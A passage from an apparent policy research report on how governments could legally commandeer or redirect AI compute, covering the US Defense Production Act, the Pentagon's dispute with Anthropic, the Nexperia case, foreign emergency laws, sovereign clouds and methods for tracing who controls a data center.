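If a company breaks contracts with other customers because it obeys the order, those customers can't win damages from it, even if a court later finds the order invalid. But the government doesn't have to cover the company's own losses. The Supreme Court described this protection as immunity, not indemnity, in *Hercules v. United States* (1996), which concerned the makers of the herbicide Agent Orange.

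The original Act also let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. Under Title I, the government can tell a cloud company what to do with its servers, but the company still owns and runs them.

### When does the Act expire?

Most of the Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026, but the deadline is now in December, according to *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026). Title I will lapse within weeks unless Congress renews it, but the protection for companies that obey orders is permanent.

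A House bill, H.R. 7688, would extend the Act to September 2031 and narrow Title I. It would let the president use priority orders only to address a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency that the government has formally declared. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a Senate version.

Title I currently requires only that the president consider an order "necessary or appropriate" for national defense. The new limit would force him to name a national emergency and connect the order to it, which would give a court something to examine. The limit would still be weaker than it looks, because he can declare a national emergency without asking Congress.

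Some critics want Congress to go further. In *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) argues that presidents of both parties have turned the Act into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. In October 2026 the Trump administration used the Act to try to raise petrol and diesel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*.

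### How well do these powers fit cloud computing?

Dodge (2024) writes in *Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act*, a Vanderbilt University paper, that the government could use the Act to build its own cloud. Since 2003 the Act's definition of national defense has included protecting critical infrastructure, and the government counts information technology as critical infrastructure. Dodge argues that the president could therefore buy AI chips under Title III, which covers purchases and subsidies, and use Title I to make chipmakers fill the government's orders first.

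Money would be the main obstacle. Congress put $588 million into the DPA's fund in fiscal year 2024. At the price IREN paid for its chips and related equipment, that would buy about 25,000 H100e, or 2.5% of the capacity at Abilene. The Pentagon has requested $30.4 billion in DPA funding for 2027, mostly for munitions, minerals and chemicals. A tenth of that request would buy about 130,000 H100e. Purchases above $50 million normally need an act of Congress, though the president can waive this requirement in an emergency.

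In an emergency, the government would more likely want a cluster that is already running, since new chips take months to install. Under Commerce Department regulations, a cloud company can't reject a rated order just because it has promised the capacity to an unrated customer. If its cluster is full, it has to displace an unrated customer to fill the order.

The regulations give more protection to a company that uses all its chips itself. Unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise, the company may reject an order for a service it has provided only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. SpaceX could perhaps have relied on this exception before it rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic, but it would now have to accept orders for at least as much capacity as it has rented out.

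The government's legal case is weaker the further its demand is from what the company already sells. The ratings in this table are rough judgments because courts have tested very little of this.

| Demand | Does the company already sell it? | Government's case under Title I |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First place in the queue for cloud capacity | Yes | Strong |
| A reserved share of a running cluster | Yes, if it rents out clusters | Fairly strong |
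| An existing AI model without the lab's limits on its use | Disputed | Uncertain |
| A retrained model | Probably not | Weak |
| Ownership of the cluster | No | None |

The outcome of a dispute over an existing model would depend on what counts as the product. The government could argue that it wants the same model on different contract terms. The lab could reply that its limits are part of the service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted version to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks both arguments are plausible, but that the broad wording of the allocation power arguably favours the government.

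Retraining a model looks much more like making a new product. The government could point out that the DPA defines "services" to include developing critical technology. But Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that if Congress had meant to make companies supply things they don't normally make, it would have said so clearly. When the FBI tried to force Apple to help unlock iPhones in 2015 and 2016, a magistrate judge in New York refused to give it a power that Congress had not granted. But the FBI was relying on a more general law, so the government would have a better case under the DPA.

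The same problem could arise with compute. A national laboratory that took over ordinary servers would be using an existing service. But if the laboratory also demanded that the cloud company rebuild the site to hold Top Secret data, the company could argue that it doesn't sell classified clouds.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Act against Anthropic. The fullest account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

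US defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used a special version, Claude Gov, on the systems of Anthropic's partners. The contract terms banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these terms and couldn't see directly how the Pentagon was using the model.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI would make possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

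Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon and its contractors, or might instead use the DPA to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

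Anthropic refused. More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic but required the company to keep providing Claude for up to six months. Hegseth did not carry out the threat to use the DPA.

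The ban on contractors could have hurt Anthropic's access to compute more than a DPA order. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell cloud services to the Pentagon. Read literally, the ban would have made them choose between that business and supplying Anthropic. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department later described the designation much more narrowly in court, saying that contractors could still use Claude for non-Pentagon work.

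Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. According to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026), one designation rests on a defense procurement law and the other on a law about supply chains across the federal government.

| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First ruling | Suspended the designation on 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation on 8 April |
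| Main ruling | For Anthropic on 27 August | For the Pentagon on 25 September, by 2–1 |
| Reasoning | The government unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, gave it no fair hearing and exceeded its legal powers | Judging the risks of a new technology was the secretary's job, and he stayed within the law and the Constitution |

The California court found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own model. It noted that the Pentagon kept negotiating with the company after the designation and told it "we are very close here". But the government is free to choose another supplier, and the D.C. ruling leaves the second designation in force. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) calls the D.C. ruling a victory for Trump and the Pentagon.

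On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

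No court has decided whether the DPA could have compelled Anthropic to drop its restrictions, but Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth didn't need to win in court if the threat of an order was enough to change a company's behaviour. Other leading labs had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for at least some of its work.

### Other emergency powers

Several other laws could affect a data center, though Congress wrote most of them for telephones, foreign assets, power plants or land.

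| Power | What triggers it | What the government may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Section 706 of the Communications Act | For wire networks, a presidential proclamation of war or a threat of war; for radio, other national emergencies too | Close communications facilities, or use and control them in return for compensation |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) | A declared national emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad | Block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest |
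| Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act | War, or an electricity emergency | Order companies to generate, connect or deliver electricity |
| Eminent domain | A law authorising the government to take the property for public use; no emergency needed | Take the property itself in return for compensation |

**Section 706** comes closest to a takeover power, because federal agencies could control the facilities. Congress extended it to wire networks in 1942, soon after Pearl Harbor. The law covers equipment "incidental" to sending messages by wire, which probably includes a data center's links to the outside world. The government could argue that it also includes the chips that generate a chatbot's replies. This seems a stretch, since the main purpose of an AI data center is computing, and sending the results is incidental. Chips training a model might not even exchange messages with anyone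 outside the building.

IEEPA is better suited to blocking the use of compute than to redirecting it. In January 2021, Trump used it to order rules that would require American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers. He could also use it to bar a foreign company from renting chips. The law broadly covers property in which a foreigner has "any interest", so the government might try to use MGX's stake in Aligned to freeze some of Aligned's business. But the government can confiscate property under this law only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from foreigners who took part in or helped with them, so it could not use the law to give an American company's cluster to a national laboratory. The Supreme Court also rejected a broad reading of the law when it struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs.

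During a winter storm in January 2026, the Energy Department used section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act to authorise the Texas grid operator to call on data centers' backup generators. The section covers producing and delivering power, and doesn't mention making customers use less. An order could get around this by telling a utility to deliver its power elsewhere. Another part of the Act lets the Energy Department issue orders to protect the grid, lasting up to 15 days at a time, after the president declares a grid security emergency, such as a cyberattack. Under either authority, the government could cause a data center to shut down but could not choose what ran there.

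Eminent domain is the only one of these powers that would let the government keep a data center permanently. The president can't use it without authority from Congress, and the existing laws mostly cover land and buildings. The military can condemn land, including for temporary use, but the company that owns an AI data center's building often doesn't own the servers inside. Taking the computing equipment at Abilene would also cost about $24 billion at IREN's price.

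The Selective Service Act, an older law still in force, also lets the president take over a plant whose owner refuses an order for "articles or materials" that Congress has authorised for the armed forces. This could cover a factory that makes servers, but it may not cover a cloud company, because a cloud company sells a service.

### What could the courts stop?

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* because neither the Constitution nor any act of Congress gave him that power. Congress had passed laws that allowed some seizures, but Truman had not used them.

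In an influential separate opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that the president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action and weakest when he acts against its will. An order for cloud capacity under Title I would start from the stronger position. A president who sent officials to run a data center without statutory authority would be in a position like Truman's, or perhaps a worse one, because Congress has let the DPA's requisition power lapse.

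The Constitution also requires the government to pay for property it takes. The owner of a seized cluster would clearly have a claim, but the lab renting it might not. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government had requisitioned a steel company's whole output for a year, so a customer lost a contract to buy steel below the market price. The Supreme Court denied the customer compensation because the government had taken the steel, not the contract.

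Eight years later, the Court reached a different result in *International Paper Co. v. United States*. The government had taken all of a power company's electricity at Niagara Falls, which left a paper mill without water. The mill won compensation because it had a property right to use that water. A lab that leases particular servers, as Anthropic does with some of its TPUs, may therefore have a better claim than one that buys a cloud service.

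A lab would usually have a weak free speech claim if the government moved its computing capacity to another customer, because that decision is mostly economic. But if the government forced it to retrain a model, the lab could argue that it was being made to express values it rejects. The Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that some algorithmic curation is protected speech, though several justices doubted how far this protection extends. A lab could also object if the government chose its cluster to punish it for criticism, the argument with which Anthropic won its case in California.

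Any of these claims may succeed too late to matter. The steel companies won in the Supreme Court only 55 days after Truman's order, but Anthropic waited 200 days for the D.C. Circuit's decision. A court can suspend an order within days, but in April the D.C. Circuit declined to do so, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the Pentagon's needs during a war. A court might also refuse to suspend an order that took half of a lab's chips.

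### An order for a third of a cluster

Suppose the Commerce Department orders an operator to reserve a third of a cluster for a national laboratory for six months. The cluster is the hypothetical one described at the start, with 100 megawatts of power and 127,000 H100e, all rented to one AI lab. The national laboratory would get about 42,000 H100e, close to the capacity of El Capitan.

| Party | Does the order bind it? | What happens to it |
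| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | Yes | Prepares the servers and receives payment from the government |
| AI lab | Not directly | Loses 42,000 H100e and keeps 85,000 |
| National laboratory | Only through its contract with the operator | Decides what runs on its third |
| Chip company, building company and landowner | No | Keep receiving rent from the operator |
| Bank | No | Keeps its claim on the servers |

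Losing the chips would also delay the lab's training. If training speed fell in proportion to the number of chips, a run with 60 days left would need 90. The lab probably wouldn't have to pay for capacity the operator couldn't deliver, even under its take-or-pay contract, but it would have to find replacement capacity in a tight market.

If the lab was paying the rate Microsoft pays IREN, six months of the missing third would have cost it about $160 million. If market rents had since risen by half, replacing that capacity would cost about $240 million. The Act protects companies that obey orders, so the lab couldn't recover the extra $80 million from the operator, and under *Omnia* it might not recover it from the government either.

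The operator might earn more from the government than it would have from the lab. It can't charge the government more than it charges for comparable orders, but that limit could be based on either the lab's old price or the current market price. At the market price, the operator would collect the $80 million that the lab had saved by signing early.

The operator's loan could be a bigger problem. CoreWeave's DDTL 5.0 loan, for example, bars the borrower from selling compute outside two named customer contracts. An emergency order could force a borrower to break such a term. The Act protects companies from "damages or penalties", but it is unclear whether that would stop a bank from demanding early repayment. The government would be wise to get the bank's consent first or promise to cover the loan payments.

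The operator could also object to the size of the order. Commerce's regulations say allocation orders should not make one company give up a disproportionate share of the market. The government could instead get 42,000 H100e by taking about 0.3% of the compute the five hyperscalers own. But chips scattered over many sites would be good enough for answering users' questions and much less useful for training one large model or running one large simulation.

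The operator's staff would have to stop the AI lab's jobs, erase the disks, separate the network and create new accounts, which could take hours or days. The national laboratory would have to bring its own software and data, and it couldn't run classified work there until the government had approved the building and cleared the staff. Even then, the servers might be poor at weapons simulations, which rely on high-precision arithmetic that the newest AI chips do slowly. If the national laboratory also wanted to run the AI lab's model on these servers, it would need a licence from the AI lab, or a second order like the one Hegseth threatened.

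## How could other governments take control of compute or chip companies?

The Chinese company Wingtech owns the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia but has not been able to run it since October 2025. A Dutch court suspended the chief executive and put an administrator in charge of Wingtech's votes. Nexperia in turn lost control of its factories in China, though it still legally owns them.

### The Dutch order and the court case

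Nexperia makes simple chips for cars and electronics, not AI chips. The United States put its owner, Wingtech, on the Entity List in December 2024. By June 2025, American officials had reportedly told the Dutch government that Nexperia would face US controls too unless it replaced its chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, according to Morgan Lewis' *Dutch and German Regulators Scrutinize Nexperia Transactions Amid US Export Pressures* (2025). On 29 September, the US extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by those on the Entity List, including Nexperia.

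The next day the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order under the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law that no minister had used before (Taylor Wessing, 2025). In a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken*, Karremans (2025) explained that his ministry had been receiving reports since 18 September that Nexperia was improperly moving money and technology to a foreign company that Zhang controlled. He also cited advanced plans to close or shrink Nexperia's European sites.

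For up to a year, Nexperia needed the Dutch government's permission to relocate parts of the company or dismiss executives, according to the company's *Update on company developments* (2025). The minister could also block or reverse harmful decisions, while ordinary production continued. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs (2025) stressed in an earlier letter with the same title that this was supervision and not a takeover.

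The court went further. On 1 October several Nexperia directors asked the Enterprise Chamber, the company law division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, to investigate the company. Within a week the court had suspended Zhang, appointed a director with a deciding vote and placed all but one of the shares under an administrator. The court's *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia* explains that the shares "are and remain the property" of Yuching Holding, through which Wingtech owns Nexperia. Yuching lost only its majority of the votes, for as long as the case lasts. The one share not under administration lets it attend shareholder meetings and see shareholder information.

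The court says the minister's order played no role in its decision. But the directors filed their request the day after the order, and the state joined the case to support them, as the ministry's *Brief van de minister van Economische Zaken* of December 2025 confirms. American pressure probably mattered too, even if Karremans was truthful when he denied acting on another country's instructions. When the court ordered a full investigation in February 2026, it cited signs that Zhang had changed the company's strategy under the threat of sanctions.

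### What the Dutch could not reach

Nexperia makes most of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain, then ships them to Asia to be cut into chips, packaged and tested. About 70% of its shipments used to come from a plant in Dongguan, China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. On 4 October 2025, four days after the Dutch order, China restricted exports from Nexperia's Chinese sites. Volvo and Volkswagen warned of factory closures, and European carmakers had no workaround until January 2026, Lawfare reports.

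China began to allow exports again after a trade deal with the United States in November. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, keeping only a duty to report transfers of equipment and knowledge between sites. The order's one-year limit has since passed, but the court's measures remain in force.

The Chinese sites did not return to Dutch control. Nexperia accuses their managers of ignoring instructions, refusing payments to the rest of the group, taking company seals and opening unauthorised bank accounts. Chinese companies use seals to sign contracts, so a manager who holds the seal can often act for the company without its owner's consent. The Dutch side supplied the Chinese sites with wafers, but the sites found other sources.

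| | Dutch company and European factories | Chinese subsidiaries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Title | Wingtech, through Yuching Holding | Nexperia, though a Chinese court has frozen its stakes |
| Votes | Court-appointed administrator | Nexperia, on paper |
| Daily management | Interim managers in the Netherlands | Local managers who don't answer to Nexperia |

The split has been expensive for both companies. Nexperia removed five Chinese subsidiaries from its accounts and recorded $1.18 billion of one-off losses for 2025, more than half its annual revenue, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Wingtech recorded a loss of about $1.3 billion on Nexperia that year. Wingtech's auditors could not vouch for its accounts because they had no access to Nexperia's financial data, Sterling reported for Reuters.

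Both sides have also gone to court. In May 2026 Wingtech sued in Dongguan for $1.2 billion and to regain control of Nexperia. The court froze about $315 million of assets, along with the stakes in the five subsidiaries. Nexperia is seeking $2 billion from Wingtech and three others for allegedly setting up a rival supply chain, according to *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026).

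On 11 November the Dutch court ordered Wingtech to withdraw the claims it had filed in China, with penalties of up to €300 million, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no effect in China. It also warns that anyone who helps breach the Chinese court's orders may be liable there (Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026)).

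Each court can enforce its rulings only against people and property within its reach. The Dutch court might be able to collect its penalties from Wingtech's Nexperia shares, and the Chinese court can hold on to Nexperia's Chinese subsidiaries.

Nexperia's ownership could change next. The court-appointed officials will ask investors whether they want a majority or minority stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026). Stefan Tilger, the interim chief executive, says the company could still reunite with its China operations, but that Wingtech should receive compensation if the split becomes permanent (TechNode, *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations*, 2026).

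### Could a court do the same to a data center company?

A Dutch court could probably use the same procedure against a cloud company based in the Netherlands, but the government can't count on this, because someone entitled to file a case would have to show good reason to doubt the company's management. The Goods Availability Act may not help either, because it covers goods, and a cloud company sells a service.

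A court order would have the same geographical limits as the one at Nexperia. Nebius, a neocloud based in Amsterdam, serves Microsoft from a data center in New Jersey. If a Dutch administrator took over the voting rights in Nebius, the staff in New Jersey might obey the new managers, but an American court could order them not to.

A data center inside the country is easier to control than Nexperia's supply chain, because the building, the power and the chips are all in one place. But if an American cloud company ran the site, a court could replace the directors of its local subsidiary and engineers in the United States might still be able to use administrator accounts to lock the new managers out.

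The host state would then have the chips but not the cloud company's software, much as Nexperia's Chinese managers had a factory but no wafers. Once its engineers had reinstalled software on the servers, the state could use them for AI, but it would still lack the cloud service and any customer data it could not decrypt.

### What can China, the EU and Britain order?

| Law | Trigger | Main power | Compensation | Review |
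| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China's National Defense Mobilization Law | The legislature's standing committee orders mobilisation over a threat to sovereignty, unity, territory or security | Requisition civilian equipment, facilities and premises; control telecoms and information networks | For direct economic losses | Courts can't review the decision to mobilise |
| China's Data Security Law | A national security or criminal investigation | Make companies hand over data | None specified | Officials need internal approval; the law sets out no specific appeal |
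| EU Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act | EU governments declare an emergency in the Council | Ask companies to put orders for crisis goods first | Payment for the order | EU courts |
| EU Chips Act | The Council declares a chip supply crisis | Make certain chip factories put orders first | A fair and reasonable price | The European Commission can revise an order; EU courts |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | An urgent threat of serious damage to welfare, the environment or security that existing law can't deal with | Requisition or confiscate property | "With or without", as the regulations provide | Parliament must approve within seven days; courts |
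| UK National Security and Investment Act 2021 | A purchase of shares, votes or assets that may threaten national security | Block or undo the purchase, or impose conditions | No automatic right | Courts |

China's mobilisation law is the broadest of these. It covers equipment that companies own or use and has no general exemption for foreign owners, so the government could requisition an American company's servers in China. It would rarely need to, because state-owned telecoms companies already run many large Chinese data centers. The Data Security Law gives the authorities access to information, possibly including AI models stored on a server, but not the right to reassign the chips.

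Requisition powers in the EU belong to national governments, and the EU itself can't requisition a data center under either of its crisis laws. A priority request under the internal market law covers goods but not cloud services, and binds only companies that accept it. That law also excludes semiconductors, which fall under the Chips Act. The Chips Act can compel only factories with a special EU status, or companies that agreed to this in return for public money. The Act would probably have done little in the Nexperia crisis, because Germany had excluded the company from some subsidies and the bottleneck was in China.

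Britain's emergency law is closer to China's. It lets ministers make regulations to requisition property, including a data center. The regulations expire after 30 days unless ministers make new ones. They must also be proportionate and respect human rights law, so taking a company's servers without payment would be hard to defend. A shortage of chips for research would not qualify as an emergency, but a war or a major cyberattack might. The government did not use these powers even during the Covid-19 pandemic.

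In November 2022, Britain used its investment law to order Nexperia to sell at least 86% of Newport Wafer Fab, a chip factory in Wales that the company had bought the year before. The American company Vishay later agreed to pay $177 million for the factory. Unlike the Dutch order, the British order led to a change of ownership, and Nexperia received the sale price. But ministers can use this law only if a qualifying deal has happened or is planned, so it would not help them take over a data center that an American company had built for itself.

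Parliament can also pass a new law in a day, as it did in April 2025 to let ministers direct British Steel, which another Chinese company owned, to keep its blast furnaces running. It could do the same for a data center if the government considered the data center important enough.

These governments can physically reach only a small part of the world's AI compute. According to Epoch AI, China has about 10% of it, and all other countries outside the United States, including Britain and those in the EU, have 18% combined.

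### When two governments give opposite orders

Suppose an American cloud company's Dutch subsidiary runs a cluster for a European AI lab. The US government sanctions the lab and tells the company to stop serving it, while the Dutch government orders the subsidiary to continue.

| | What it can enforce | What it can't enforce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Fines on the parent company, prosecution of its American managers, and limits on new chips and software updates | Physical removal of the servers from the Netherlands |
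| Netherlands | Fines on the subsidiary, damages for the lab, continued power, and possibly seizure of the servers under national law | Orders to engineers in the United States to restore an account |

As in the Gulf, the US government could act immediately through the operator, and more slowly by withholding new chips. The Dutch government could respond by taking the servers and reinstalling them, but the lab would be offline in the meantime.

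The company also has to decide which penalty would hurt it more. Most American cloud companies would probably obey the US government, because they depend on the American market and their senior managers live in the US.

A European company with a large American business faces similar pressure. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland cancelled its phone and internet contracts with the German branch of Bank Melli Iran, shortly after the United States restored sanctions on the bank. About half of the Telekom group's revenue came from the United States. An EU law known as the blocking statute forbids EU companies from complying with certain foreign sanctions. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a German court could annul the cancellation under this statute, but had to consider whether annulment would cause Telekom disproportionate losses.

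The statute applies only to listed foreign laws, mainly US sanctions against Cuba and Iran. The EU would normally have to add the relevant American law to the list before the statute could be used against a US order that cut off AI compute. Even then, a fine or an award of damages would not restore the service. Diplomacy, rather than a court ruling, eased the Nexperia export crisis, and a dispute over a large data center might well end the same way.

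### Would European sovereign clouds keep running?

A sovereign cloud is a cloud service designed to reduce foreign control over its data and operations. How well it could withstand an American order depends on who owns it, who administers it and whose software it uses.

| Arrangement | Example | Effect of a US order to stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| American owner, separate European subsidiary | Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud in Germany | Binds the parent; European staff may be able to keep the service running |
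| European operator, American software | Bleu, which Orange and Capgemini created to offer Microsoft's cloud in France | Doesn't directly bind the operator, but could end updates and support |
| European operator, mostly its own or open software | OVHcloud in France | Mainly affects supplies of American chips and parts |

Amazon designed its service to keep working without a connection to the rest of its cloud. Staff in the EU run it, and Amazon says they would have access to a copy of the source code in an emergency. But Amazon still owns the subsidiary and can normally replace its directors. Microsoft has promised to challenge in court any order to suspend its European cloud services. This might delay a shutdown but would not prevent one if Microsoft lost.

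A sovereign cloud would make a Nexperia-style intervention much more effective. A court could suspend the American parent's voting rights, and the local staff would already have the accounts, code and skills to keep the servers running. The Dutch had no cooperative managers like this inside Nexperia's Chinese factories.

A sovereign cloud would still depend on deliveries of American chips, and its users could immediately lose access to the best American AI models. OpenAI or Anthropic could withdraw a model that it serves from its own systems, even if every server in Europe stayed on. Users could keep running open-weight models, which they can download, but the best of these are some months behind.

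## How can an outsider trace who controls a particular data center?

Permits, company filings, press reports and satellite images usually let an outsider work out which companies own, run and use a large data center. It is much harder to learn when one of those companies could cut off or replace another. Registers of company owners help little with either task, because governments set them up to find people who hide money.

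### The person behind the company

A criminal can hide money in a company that belongs to another company, perhaps in a third country. Anti-money-laundering rules therefore make banks identify a customer's beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls it. The international standard has three steps:

1. The bank looks for anyone with a large stake, whether direct or through other companies. The usual threshold is 25%.
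2. It looks for anyone who controls the company by other means, such as a right to appoint most of the directors, or a relative who holds shares on their behalf.
3. If it finds nobody, it records the senior manager who directs the company.

Suppose an investor owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 40% of a data center's landlord. The investor's indirect stake is 24% (60% of 40%), just under the threshold. But if the holding company can appoint most of the landlord's directors, the investor controls the landlord through it, and the second step should reveal this. If instead five unrelated investors each own 20% of the landlord and none has special rights, the bank can record only the manager.

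The United States has mostly abandoned its own register. From January 2024, tens of millions of companies had to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). In March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States, and in August 2026 it made the exemption permanent, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies* (2026). Only foreign companies registered to do business in a US state may still have to report, and they need to list only their non-American owners. FinCEN will also delete the information Americans have supplied.

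An SPV formed in Delaware doesn't have to report its owners to the federal beneficial ownership register, even if a foreign state fund owns all of it. The public has never been able to search that register. Banks must still identify the owners of companies that open accounts, but they don't publish what they find. Since February 2026, they no longer have to repeat the check each time an existing customer opens another account.

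EU countries have kept their registers of companies' beneficial owners but restricted access to them. The EU's Court of Justice ended general public access in November 2022, ruling that it interfered too much with owners' privacy. A 2024 directive gives access to people with a legitimate interest in fighting money laundering, terrorist financing or related crimes. Journalists and campaign groups can qualify, but someone who only wants to know who controls an AI cluster might not.

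### Ownership tests in US export rules

The US Affiliates Rule of September 2025, which brought Nexperia under export restrictions, covers companies that are at least 50% owned by companies on US export restriction lists. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the rule adds together the direct and indirect stakes of all listed owners, so a company with three such owners holding 20% each would be covered.

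Exporters have to trace this ownership themselves, because the government's screening list doesn't include every affiliate. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, if an exporter knows that a listed company owns part of a customer but can't find out how much, it must resolve that uncertainty or get a licence.

The government suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. The 50% threshold could also change. The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, asked in 2025 whether to lower it, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025).

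Under the November 2026 rule on renting compute to Chinese companies, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the main test is where the customer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters. Data centers must also investigate any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control of their customers. The rule doesn't use an ownership percentage.

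This was a large change, because the bureau had held since 2009 that providing cloud computing was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new rule also counts linked data centers together, so an operator can't stay under the limit by dividing a customer's work among sites that share resources. Operators that already supply large amounts of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That gives them until about 17 February 2027.

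An earlier proposal would have covered more customers. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to identify all their foreign customers, along with anyone who owned at least 25% of a customer or had substantial control over it. The companies would also have had to report foreigners who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement relied on an order by President Biden that President Trump revoked in January 2025, and the department does not appear to have finalised the rest of the proposal.

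Customer identification is more relevant to compute than a shareholder register because it starts with the company that receives the computing power. But the cloud company keeps the records, and an outsider would normally see them only if a dispute reached court.

### Why ownership tests miss the user

Larry Ellison owns about 40% of Oracle, which owns the chips at Abilene. Listed companies are usually exempt from the 25% test, but if it applied to them, it would identify Ellison as Oracle's beneficial owner. It would not identify OpenAI, which decides what runs on the chips and doesn't need Oracle shares to do so. It would also miss Crusoe, which can turn off the cooling, and the banks that lent money for the buildings.

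Lowering the threshold would only add more of Oracle's shareholders. "Control by other means" doesn't solve the problem either, because it refers to control of a company, and OpenAI controls only the use of some of Oracle's property.

Two tests described earlier come closer. The accounting test for leases depends on who directs the use of an asset, and the US foreign-investment test takes account of vetoes over important contracts. But each test only determines whether a given party has control, while several parties usually hold different powers over a data center.

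### A procedure for tracing control

Tracing compute requires the same persistence as tracing money, but it starts with the site and its chips:

1. Identify the party at each layer: land, power, building, chips, server administration and use. Add the investors and lenders behind each one.
2. For each party, list whether it can decide what runs, stop it, or give the capacity to someone else. Note its technical ability separately from its legal right.
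3. Find out what triggers each right and how much notice the holder must give.
4. Record how reliable each answer is and the date of the evidence.

| To find | Documents to check | What they often leave out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landowner and ground lease | County land records, including any memorandum of lease (a short public notice that a lease exists) | Rent and default terms |
| Developer and building plans | Air and building permits, tax agreements | The tenant's name |
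| Power supplier | Utility commission cases, grid connection records, air permits for generators | Customers' names and contract terms |
| Lenders to the building's owner | Mortgages in county land records | Who holds the loan now |
| Lenders with a claim on the chips | Financing statements, which lenders file with a state to register their claims | The amount owed and the events that count as a default |
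| Chip owner and operator | Annual reports, prospectuses and contracts filed by listed companies | Prices and other terms that the company has blacked out |
| User | Company announcements, prospectuses and press reports | Its share of the capacity |

Permits are a good place to start because they often contain the name of the SPV behind a project. A researcher can then search for that name in land records and state loan filings, where a search for "Meta" or "Oracle" might find nothing. In the US, these loan filings, called financing statements, are usually in the state where the borrower was formed, which may be far from the data center.

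Such records can reveal a lot about a building before it opens. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* covers the two buildings that Crusoe is adding beside the Stargate campus, using an air permit application (with blueprints on page 391), a company announcement, and satellite images of land clearing. A regulatory filing lists the expected completion dates as 17 September and 11 November 2027.

Researchers can estimate a site's size by counting its cooling units in satellite images, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* acknowledges that the chips' owner and user may remain unclear. Even after a perfect analysis of a site, Epoch says, "we may still be in the dark about who uses it" (quoted in TechSpot). Outsiders have to get the names of the owner and user from documents or people.

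### Who controls the Stargate campus in Abilene?

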